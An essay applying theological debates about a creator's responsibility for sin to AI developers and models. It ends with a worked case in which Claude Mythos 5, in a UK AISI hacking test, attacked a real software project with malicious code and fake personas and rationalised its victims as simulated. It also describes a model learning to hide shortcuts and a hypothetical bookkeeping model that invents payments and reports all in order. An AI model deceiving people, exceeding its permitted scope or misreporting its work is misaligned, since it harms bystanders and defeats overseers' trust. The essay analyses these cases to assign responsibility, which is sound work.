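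But developers cannot claim ignorance forever. Google now gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. A developer who read about it and then applied the same penalty could no longer call the result a surprise. Anyone judging the developers therefore needs to find out when they learned of a problem and what they could still change then.

### What developers write down

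Some developers publish a specification, a document that sets out how they want a model to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic also trains Claude on the document, and Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. Augustine asked God to give what God commands, in the prayer that angered Pelagius, and Anthropic is attempting something similar with Claude.

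Askell and colleagues write that training is still far from perfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. They promise to report openly where Claude's behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended. They also expect that parts of their thinking may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong".

One of their examples shows why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this would not help. Claude might learn the broader lesson that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, which its developers would not have intended.

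Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic as ultimately responsible for Claude. They acknowledge that competition, limited time and immature science affect how the company makes Claude, but say that Anthropic still takes full responsibility for its own actions. This statement does not specify what the company would owe to someone Claude harmed.

They also explain why a company that considers AI potentially very dangerous builds it anyway, calling this a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they think it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. An open theist's God would need the same kind of reason for taking a risk. Their reason depends on the claim that powerful AI is coming regardless, which becomes more likely to be true as more companies act on it.

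A specification is useful evidence of what a company wanted, but the company wrote it and has an interest in looking careful. It also doesn't show what the training rewarded. To find that out, a judge would need to see the graders, the test results and the discussions before release.

### Who made it, and from what

In these debates, God is the sole maker of creatures, whereas a model has many makers. The person who designed a grader may never meet the person who approved the release. Other companies then build products on the model and give it their own instructions. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the constitution's authors, so earlier models helped to specify later ones. Perhaps nobody involved knew everything that mattered, although the company as a whole had the information.

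Developers also resemble Paul's potter more than God does. A potter does not make his clay, but most of the theologians believed God had made the clay too. Developers start from text that other people wrote, including lies and cruelty. They can reasonably say they did not invent these, though they decided what to collect and what to filter out.

Paul asked who a human being is to talk back to God, but people can challenge a company. Courts can order it to pay damages, governments can regulate it, and the people its models harm can demand an explanation. The table compares God, as the theologians described him, with a team of developers.

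| | God | AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Infallible knowledge of all that will happen, though open theists make an exception for free choices | Test results, statistical predictions and guesses, some of which arrive too late |
| Power | Could have made any creature or none, and can stop any act | Can choose data, graders and safeguards, and can retrain or withdraw a model, but cannot reliably produce the dispositions they want |
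| Intention | One plan, in which theologians dispute whether sin is an aim or a side effect | Several aims, including safety and profit, with results that nobody intended |
| Number of makers | One | Many people and companies, sometimes with help from earlier models |
| Source of the material | God made it | Mostly other people's writing, which the developers select |
| Answerability to others | None, according to al-Ash'ari and Cottrell; others hold that God must at least be just | Courts, governments, customers and the people their models affect |

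## Which answers carry over to a fallible maker

Most theological answers about blame depend on something their authors believed about God, for example that he cannot be mistaken. Engineers are often mistaken, so a judge cannot simply write "the company" wherever a theologian wrote "God". The judge can instead check each answer in three steps:

1. Find the premise about God that the answer needs.
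2. Ask whether a team of engineers meets it.
3. If the team does not, remove the premise and see what is left.

Here we assume for the sake of argument that the model is an agent that can deserve blame. List suggests that people who try to build ethical AI may in effect be trying to build such an agent, so the assumption may matter in practice even if no current model is one.

Philosophers have published a few such comparisons. In The Conversation, Danks and Kirby compare developers with the God of the medieval theologians, but note that developers "are not omniscient gods". Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, asks whether being designed gives an AI system an excuse. Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, asks whether something like the free will defence could justify giving AI systems autonomy. The table shows where their work applies, and the other comparisons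 are inferences from the doctrines.

| Answer | What it needs from God | Does a team of engineers meet this? | Basis of the comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being foreknown does not excuse | Infallible knowledge of each act | No, it has estimates | The Conversation |
| God selects free creatures | Knowledge of what each possible creature would do | No, it tests models it has already made | Inference |
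| Augustine on rebuke and inherited guilt | Nothing for rebuke; for guilt, that everyone sinned in Adam | Rebuke carries over, guilt does not | Inference |
| Edwards on inability | Nothing | The question does not arise | Inference |
| Theological compatibilism | For some versions, God's testimony or a special way of causing | No | Gudmunsen |
| Acquisition | That God alone causes every act | No, though it may run the computers | Inference |
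| Permission | Knowledge, power to prevent, and the right to permit | Partly | Aslantatar |
| God is exempt or has hidden reasons | Supreme authority or perfect goodness | No | Inference |

### Estimates and tests

The argument that foreknowledge excuses Peter depends on a belief that cannot be wrong. Makers' predictions about a model can be wrong, so the argument does not excuse the model for doing what they predicted.

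The forecast still affects the team's guilt. Suppose tests suggest that a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, and the team expects people to have ten million conversations with it every day. If the estimate is right, the team should expect about 100 conversations a day to include dangerous advice. Nobody can tell in advance which ones, but the team cannot say afterwards that it did not know anyone would get such advice.

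Molina's God compares creatures before making any of them, but developers have to build a model before they can test it, and the tests may give wrong results. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model, and 15 of them lie to users when a lie is convenient. The test catches two thirds of the versions that lie and never fails an honest one. Ten versions pass, and five of those lie.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If a team's method produces only liars, each new version has a one in three chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one liar will pass within five attempts is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87 per cent. A judge should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed.

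Molina's God is easier to excuse if he had no better creature to choose, and so is an AI team that had no better version to release. But a team can usually wait or release nothing.

How the team chose also affects whether it can condemn the model later. Cyr retells a case of Todd's about two commanders in a Nazi camp. Each orders a guard named Thomas to watch the fence and sound the alarm if prisoners escape. Steffen wants the prisoners caught. Jonas secretly opposes the regime but has to send somebody to keep up appearances, so he picks Thomas as the man most likely to let them go. Thomas sounds the alarm and the prisoners die. Jonas can blame Thomas for this, but Steffen can't. Similarly, a team can condemn its model for lying if it picked the version its tests showed to be most honest, but it can't condemn the model for flattery if it picked a flatterer because flattery sells subscriptions.

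### Blaming the model

Augustine's defence of rebuke as medicine requires only that rebuke improves people. Developers correct models mainly by training them further, which may work whether or not the model deserved it. But correction can also backfire, as in the Google training run that Dragan and Popa described, where a misplaced penalty taught a model to hide its shortcuts. A superior at Hadrumetum could likewise have had trouble telling whether a rebuke had reformed a monk or only taught him to hide his faults, though developers can at least test for the difference.

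Altehenger et al. point out that List's account of holding AI responsible leaves out blame, and they ask whether it makes sense to blame AI systems. Blame meant as correction makes sense only if it reaches something that can change. A user who scolds a chatbot usually affects only the rest of that conversation.

The doctrine of inherited guilt does not carry over to AI. A model may learn to lie from human writing or from an earlier model whose answers it imitated, but it inherits the disposition to lie and not the guilt, because it did not tell those earlier lies.

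Copies are a harder case. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a being that splits into five nearly identical beings, each of which remembers its life before the split. If the original being had stolen something, each of the five could claim to have been present at the theft much more plausibly than anyone can claim to have been present in Adam when he sinned. A copy made before the theft would have no such connection to it.

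Augustine's early rule, that nobody is at fault for lacking what he never received, also needs no special premise about God. Under this rule, a model that never received good dispositions would not be to blame for lacking them. Edwards would still blame the model, because his test does not depend on where an inclination came from.

To apply his test, a judge asks whether the model would have done right if it had been inclined to. If a model fails to warn a user about a dangerous drug because it never learned of the danger, or because a filter deleted its warning, it is like the prisoner behind the locked gate. If it knew of the danger and kept quiet because it was set on pleasing the user, it is like the proud prisoner. Developers can test this by giving the model a strong reason to speak and seeing whether the warning appears.

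The test works only if the model has inclinations of its own. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that a system can write that one action is better than another without deciding to do either. A judge should therefore pay more attention to what the model does when it has tools and real choices. If an inclination appears because a user told the model to play a villain, and is gone in the next conversation, it is probably not the model's own.

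The old dispute about Diana and Ernie is over whether Edwards was right to ignore origins, and philosophers are now having the same dispute about AI. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that artificial agents cannot be responsible because being designed makes them like manipulated human beings. Gudmunsen replies that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although such agents would be harder to build on some theories than on others.

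Two of the theologians' supporting arguments don't carry over to AI models. Hart could appeal to God's testimony that people are responsible, but no comparable authority has testified about models, and the company that makes a model has an interest in the answer. McCann could say that God creates people already acting and does nothing *to* them, but training repeatedly adjusts an existing network until it behaves differently.

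Cyr argues that having a designer doesn't change a creature's control, and so doesn't change its blame. This argument needs neither support. Two cases in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2020) make the argument harder to accept. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose makers built it to want, from its first thought, to dive into the Sun on a scientific mission. Second Probe starts with childish values, grows up with robot parents, goes to school, and eventually chooses the same dive. At launch the two may be identical except for their memories.

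Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe is arguably more fully responsible for its choice than Sun Probe, because it had the chance to consider other values. On Cyr's reasoning, the two are equally responsible. Schwitzgebel and Garza's judgment is more natural, but if Second Probe's upbringing determined its choice, that chance did not obviously give it any more say in the matter. Its history may matter mainly as evidence that its values can survive reflection, and a judge could look for such evidence in Sun Probe too.

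When a being acquires its values may also matter. Mele is undecided about Ernie but, according to Cyr, is sure that a person is not responsible for acting on alien values that somebody secretly gave him partway through his life. Cyr disagrees. If Mele is right, a model that a customer downloaded and retrained to deceive people has a better excuse than one whose developers made it deceitful from the start, provided the downloaded model had settled values for the customer to replace.

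Al-Ash'ari held that God creates every human act as it happens. A company that runs a model on its own computers is in a similar position, in that no answer appears until its machines have done every calculation. But the machines calculate from the model's internal numbers, so a university that ran the same model on its own computers would get much the same answers. Supplying the computers therefore does not make the act the company's. If the model has goals, they also help produce what it does, whereas on al-Ash'ari's view a person's wants do not help produce their acts.

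His contrast between walking and trembling is still useful. A lie that serves the model's goals is like walking, while a garbled sentence caused by a faulty chip is like trembling. If the company inserts an advertisement into the model's answer, the advertisement is the company's act.

### The company's defence

The right to permit an act is the hardest of Arminius's conditions for a company to meet. Edwards based God's right to permit sins on God's ownership of the universe, including the people whom sins would hurt, but a company owns at most the model.

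A good reason for taking a risk does not give someone this authority. A chemist who correctly believes that a new drug would save more people than it killed still has no right to put it in the water supply. Likewise, a company that exposes strangers to a serious risk needs both a good enough reason and some authority to act on it, from the law or from the people exposed. The company may also lose its power to prevent harm, because it cannot take back a model that other people have downloaded.

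Aslantatar asks whether AI autonomy could be justified despite the harm it causes, as many believers think human freedom is. This version of the free will defence fails when closer supervision could prevent the harm with little loss of usefulness, as it often can. Believers value freedom for its own sake, whereas companies mostly give models autonomy because it makes them more useful.

A company also cannot claim that morality does not apply to it, as some theologians say of God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if morality does not apply to God, God can be neither blamed nor praised. Companies want praise for being careful.

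Hidden reasons are a little more defensible, because a company may have to keep some things secret, such as a security flaw criminals could exploit. But believers trust God's undisclosed reasons because they think he is perfectly good and wise. A company is fallible, so it has to show its reasons to someone who can keep them secret and is free to reject them, such as a court or an independent auditor.

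### Guilt that God could not have

A God who cannot be mistaken cannot be careless, so theologians had little to say about carelessness. Suppose a model tells users that it has sent emails when it has not. The team that made it could be in any of these positions:

- It intended the falsehood, because users like to hear that a job is done.
- It was practically certain this would happen and released the model for other reasons.
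- It was reckless: it knew of a serious risk and took it without a good enough reason.
- It was negligent: it did not know of the risk, but a careful team would have.
- It was blameless, because a careful team would not have found the fault either.

Curley accuses the open theist's God of recklessness. Negligence has no real counterpart in the theology, because it means not knowing what one ought to have known. The closest thing is Aquinas's test for the pilot of a wrecked ship. A judge can adapt it by asking whether the team could have found the fault and whether it should have looked.

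How hard a maker should have looked for a fault depends on how likely the fault was, how much harm it would do and how much it would cost to check. Suppose a fault would do $1 million of damage, and a $10,000 test would catch it four times out of five. If the team puts the chance of the fault at 5 per cent, the test prevents on average 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $40,000 of damage, so the team has no good excuse for skipping it. If the team puts the chance at 1 per cent, the figure falls to $8,000 and skipping the test looks reasonable. A judge therefore needs to know where the estimate came from, and whether the team made it before or after deciding to skip the test.

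Porter (2021) examines harms from autonomous systems that nobody foresaw. These harms support the idea of a responsibility gap, in which no human had enough knowledge or control to be responsible. A judge who asks why nobody foresaw the harm will sometimes find someone responsible, since failing to look can itself be the fault. But if a careful team could not have found the problem, nobody on the team is to blame. It may still be fair to make the company pay for the damage, since it profits from the model.

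A fallible maker also has duties after its work is finished. Chopra (2015), in *Schwitzgebel On Our Moral Duties To Artificial Intelligences*, quotes Schwitzgebel's principle that people have a special obligation to clean up messes they had a hand in creating. Schwitzgebel was thinking of the AI's own well-being, but the principle applies equally to people the AI harms. Developers should watch for faults after release, warn users, and retrain or withdraw the model if necessary. A team that was blameless at release becomes blameworthy if it learns of a serious fault and does nothing. A company that lets people download its model must check it more thoroughly beforehand, because it gives up much of its ability to repair the model later.

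### Blame among many makers

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Taddeo and Floridi: "With distributed agency comes distributed responsibility." *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes treating responsibility as a role that people and machines share within a larger system, rather than as an individual trait. This may help a company decide who should check what, but it doesn't show who deserves blame, because someone can have a role and perform it well. Guilt also isn't a fixed amount divided among the people involved, so it doesn't vanish when a thousand employees take part.

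Suppose an engineer knows that the grader rewards confident answers, a tester knows that the model guesses when it is unsure, and a manager sells the model to pharmacies. Each works carefully with the information they have, but a customer still takes the wrong dose. Perhaps none of the three is to blame. The fault more likely lies with whoever had the job of telling the manager what the engineer and the tester knew, or with the executives if they gave nobody that job.

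Similar questions arise between companies. *Moral responsibility for computationally designed products* (Douglas et al., 2021) argues that when people design a product with the help of a computational system, both they and the system's developers are morally responsible for flaws in the product. Likewise, a pharmacy chain that builds a service on somebody else's model can test it on prescriptions, and the developer can test whether the model guesses. If neither runs these tests, each is at fault for its own omission.

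### What makers owe the AI

If a model can deserve blame, its makers may also be able to wrong it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) discuss "human-grade" AI, which would reason like a human being and have a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. They argue that the makers of such an AI would owe it more than they owe human strangers, because they would be responsible for its existence and for much of its character. They compare the relationship to those between employer and employee, parent and child, and deity and creature. The comparison to a deity may fit best when someone has profound control over the AI's features and surroundings.

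A maker might reply, like Paul's potter, that the AI has no right to complain because it owes him its existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an owner who decides to stop paying $10 a month to maintain a robot so that he can buy a magazine subscription, and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare him to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old son to save money for a boat. The parents say they would never have had him if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen. If the robot really is like a person, the owner's excuse is no better than the parents'.

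*Creatures and creators* applies judgments about human makers to God. If human makers would have to look after the AI they made, it becomes more pressing to ask why God lets his creatures suffer.

In their 2020 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza also consider makers who give an AI bad values. They discuss a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel that wants restaurant diners to eat it. They think the cow badly undervalues itself, but blame its creators, not the cow. Edwards would presumably have blamed the cow as well. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers should give a human-grade AI time to examine its values and perhaps change them. They admit that such an AI might be less useful and more dangerous, and that it might be wise never to make one.

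Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, goes further and argues that nobody should design an AI person to always protect human interests and share human goals, because a person with self-respect must be able to refuse and, if sufficiently oppressed, to rebel. Augustine would have disagreed, because he thought the saints' inability to sin was the greatest freedom.

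Schwitzgebel is convincing about servility, since it seems wrong to create a person who is willing to die for somebody's dinner. His view is harder to accept for firm values in general. Parents do not wrong a daughter by raising her so that she could never bring herself to torture anyone. A maker who leaves an AI free to harm people also still needs the authority to expose them to that risk.

A company also differs from an ordinary parent. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that creates an AI, Emma, for its own purposes. OpenMind can foresee that training Emma to serve those purposes will harm her, and that the harm will not be mainly for her benefit. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) discusses whether it is in such a being's interest to exist at all, a question close to the complaint of the brother in hell.

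### Whether the comparison misleads

A sceptic could say that theology adds nothing here, because answers that depend on what is special about God do not apply to a company, and the rest are ordinary ethics that a judge could have worked out without theology.

The comparison may even do harm. Theologians knew that Pharaoh was a person, whereas an AI model may not be one. *Beyond Personhood* argues that a standard account of who can be held responsible begins to fail when people apply it to AI. Calling a faulty product a sinner also suits its manufacturer, because it likens the manufacturer to a god and directs anger at the product. People can also easily confuse the roles in theological comparisons. *How much like us?* (2025) describes a tendency to put AI in God's position relative to humans, although humans made it.

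Theologians spent centuries arguing about a maker who chooses the inclinations of what he makes. In doing so, they examined several defences that AI companies may now offer: that the company only permitted the harm, that the model made its own choice, or that there were good reasons the company cannot disclose. The ordinary ethics of making things fits this case less well because it comes mostly from products, which have no inclinations, and from children, whose inclinations parents cannot choose by trying out 20 versions and keeping one. However, theology cannot show that a model is an agent, and if it is not one, only the questions about its makers remain.

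The sceptic's worry about flattering manufacturers is serious only if blaming the model makes the company less guilty. Even Edwards rejected the principle that blaming a creature makes its maker less guilty, although it would have helped him clear God of blame.

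## A worked case judged step by step

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. It did this during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what new models can do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, both published on 23 October 2026, examine why.

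UK AISI set an exercise in which a model must find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. In ten runs a model acted against real people or organisations, and nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

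Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended route off limits. After permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 tried to reach the network through a public software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and wrote to the maintainers as if it were human. When an outsider warned them about the code, it created another fake person to vouch for it. A maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no real-world harm.

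### What each party knew, intended and did

In the theological cases, one God supplies both a creature's nature and its circumstances. Here Anthropic supplied the model's nature and the institute its circumstances, so a judge has to examine Anthropic and the institute as well as the model.

| | Knew | Intended | Did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | That its models sometimes showed milder forms of this behaviour | Nothing like this, as far as anyone has shown | Trained the model and let the institute test it without filters |
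| The institute | That the model had internet access and no filters, but not that it would turn on real people | To measure hacking ability inside a simulated network | Set the task, with a mistake in it, and did not watch the runs live |
| Mythos 5 | Disputed, because it called its targets simulated despite evidence that they were real | To finish the task | Submitted the code and deceived the maintainers |

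Before the test, Anthropic had judged the overall alignment risk from Mythos 5 to be low. In a September post about other incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had already seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation. But Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of anything this severe. None included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution.

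The institute's trouble ran from 25 to 28 July. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into real systems during three other tests. A judge should also ask whether Anthropic knew about any of these break-ins before 25 July and, if so, whether it warned the institute.

The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models. It says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

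It is less clear what Anthropic's training gave the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, suspect that training favoured reasoning, true or not, that lets a model finish its task. When Anthropic investigated one of the other incidents, it found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but this did not become more common during training. So nobody has yet shown that Anthropic's training rewarded the fault.

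### Whether the model has an excuse

Suppose again that Mythos 5 is the kind of thing that can deserve blame. The faulty instructions may have made it impossible to solve the exercise within the rules, but the model could still have reported that it could not solve it. The institute found the same kind of behaviour in some runs where the model had all the instructions it needed.

Ignorance would be a better excuse. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had no way of knowing they were real, Edwards would excuse it, as he excuses a man for not thanking a benefactor he has never heard of.

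Järviniemi and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work, made just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on working. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet even with all 16 additions, it carried on attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

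The model often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it cited the year, 2026, as evidence, though that was the actual year. Every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue.

This looks like the behavior of a person who avoids finding out something inconvenient, and people usually blame that kind of ignorance. But the same evidence can also suggest that the model lacks moral thought and isn't a fit subject for blame. The added facts changed what it said, but it kept acting the same way until an outright prohibition stopped it in most runs.

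Anthropic's replays complicate this. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early in the run. When researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might get hurt, the figure fell to 13 per cent. So the thought of harm could affect what it did, at least early on. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the record showed that the developers were real.

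These were all replays with simulated surroundings, so they are imperfect evidence about the original run. The model's statements about what it believed are even weaker evidence. In July, Anthropic concluded that models in the three other incidents had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements.

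The deception was the model's own act, if it can act at all. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and the fake accounts served its goal, so the deception was more like walking, which is voluntary, than trembling, which is not. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with the faulty instructions. The testers had meant it to use that route, but the model had only its instructions to go by, so on the reasoning Calvin applied to Absalom, it was still disobeying.

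### What the institute and Anthropic must answer for

Neither organisation intended the attack, so the judge has to ask whether each took enough care. The institute's fault looks like negligence. It gave capable hacking models an open connection, with no system designed to monitor them as they worked, and relied on a judgment it had made about weaker models. Other testers commonly did the same, which makes the mistake easier to understand but doesn't show that the institute was careful. The institute also had no authority to expose the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part, to this risk.

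Anthropic is harder to judge. It knew about the tendency but not how far it went, and it is always easier to think of the missing test afterwards. But it knew that partners ran its models without filters. It has since set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models this way, and the judge should ask why it did not set them earlier.

The institute stopped the test within an hour of its security team noticing something wrong, and it later notified the people affected. This counts in its favour, though it does not excuse the earlier decision. Much of the evidence comes from the two organisations being judged. The institute is sharing its transcripts with METR, a nonprofit, for an independent review.

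### Six thousand expected wrongs

The UK test involved a few runs under unusual conditions. Developers more often have to decide about a small fault in a product that many people will use. Suppose a company makes a model that keeps accounts for small firms. When the books do not balance, the model sometimes invents a payment and tells the owner that everything is in order. It does this in 12 of 10,000 test runs, or 0.12 per cent. The company releases it for 5 million similar tasks:

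5,000,000 × 0.0012 = 6,000 false entries

Because the estimate rests on only twelve cases, the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3,100 to 10,500. The company does not know which firms will get a false entry, but it can be practically certain that thousands will.

The estimate also depends on how similar customers' books are to those in the test. Suppose only 40 of the 10,000 test tasks had books that nobody could honestly balance, and all 12 false entries came from those. The model then makes false entries in 30 per cent of such tasks. If 2 per cent of customers' books are also impossible to balance honestly, the company should expect 5,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 30,000 false entries. The rate could also be misleading if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule this out for Anthropic's newer models, which attacked much less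 often than Mythos 5 but were also more likely to suspect an alignment test.

Now consider three versions of the company.

**The company intended the false entries.** It trained the model to invent payments because owners who see balanced books renew their subscriptions. The company cannot name the victims, but that makes no difference, because someone who poisons one bottle in a thousand still intends to poison whoever buys it. This company is also in no position to condemn the model for dishonesty.

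**It foresaw them at this rate.** The company did not want any false entries, but it saw the 12 cases and released the model because it was useful. Suppose each false entry costs a customer $300, so the expected 6,000 would cost customers $1.8 million. A second check would cost $400,000 and catch nine false entries out of ten, preventing $1.62 million of losses. A company that skips this check is reckless. If it pays for the check, about 600 false entries remain, and it still needs a good reason for exposing people to them.

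This version has a real parallel. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model, before its public release, for the kind of attack that Mythos 5 had attempted. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the model tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of simulated runs. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the runs were hacking exercises with the filters off, and the model usually said that the results it was seeing were fabricated. But once OpenAI had the figure, it could not claim to be surprised by a similar attack in a similar exercise.

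**It missed them because nobody tested.** An outside auditor finds the 12 cases after release. Whether the company was negligent depends partly on how much testing would have revealed the fault. If each run has a 0.12 per cent chance of producing a false entry, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is 1 − 0.9988ⁿ:

| Test runs | Chance of seeing at least one false entry |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 11% |
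| 1,000 | 70% |
| 2,500 | 95% |

Bad luck could easily explain why a team missed the fault in 100 tests, but not why a team that ran no tests missed it. Someone also has to recognise the fault when it appears, which is difficult here because an invented payment makes the books look right. Still, false entries are an obvious thing to look for in an accounting product.

The model has the same inclinations and knowledge and acts the same way in all three versions, so most judges should reach the same verdict on it each time. Someone who agrees with Turner might excuse it only in the first version, because the company planned the wrong in that one.

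### Where careful judges would still disagree

Suppose the company pays for the second check and 600 false entries remain, where human bookkeepers doing the same work would have made 2,000. One judge may approve the release because it means 1,400 fewer wrongs. Another may object that the 600 victims are not the same people as the 2,000, and that the company needs permission to put them at risk. The company could get that permission from customers by telling them the error rate, but getting it from a bank that lends money based on the accounts would be much harder. The second judge seems right that a lower total is not enough to justify the release, but it is hard to say how much risk a useful product may impose on people nobody can ask.

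Two judges could also agree about everything Mythos 5 did but disagree about whether to blame it, if one follows Edwards and the other is a libertarian. Further replays could show how firmly the model is inclined to put its task first, but they can't settle that dispute. They are more likely to help determine whether the model ignored the harm or failed to think of it, which matters to both judges.

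### Mistakes to avoid

The institute says that its own choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but that alone doesn't reduce the model's guilt or Anthropic's. A court can divide a $1.8 million loss among several defendants, but the UK test caused no known loss to divide, and each party may still have been at fault. The faulty instructions may partly excuse the model, but only because they made its task harder.

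Being predictable also doesn't excuse a wrong. An insurer can estimate how many burglaries a city will have next year without making any burglar innocent. Being able to predict the 6,000 false entries makes the accounting company's position worse, because it could have planned for them. It therefore can't excuse them by saying that all software has some error rate and nobody should be shocked.

Finally, a judge should not say that someone permitted a risk nobody had considered. The institute permitted internet access, but it did not permit a model to deceive a stranger, because it had not anticipated that a model would use the access that way. Saying "permitted" flatters the institute, though it may sound harsher, because it suggests that somebody weighed the danger and had a reason to accept it. Before using the word, a judge should ask for evidence from before the event, such as a note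 that names the risk, estimates it and records who accepted it.
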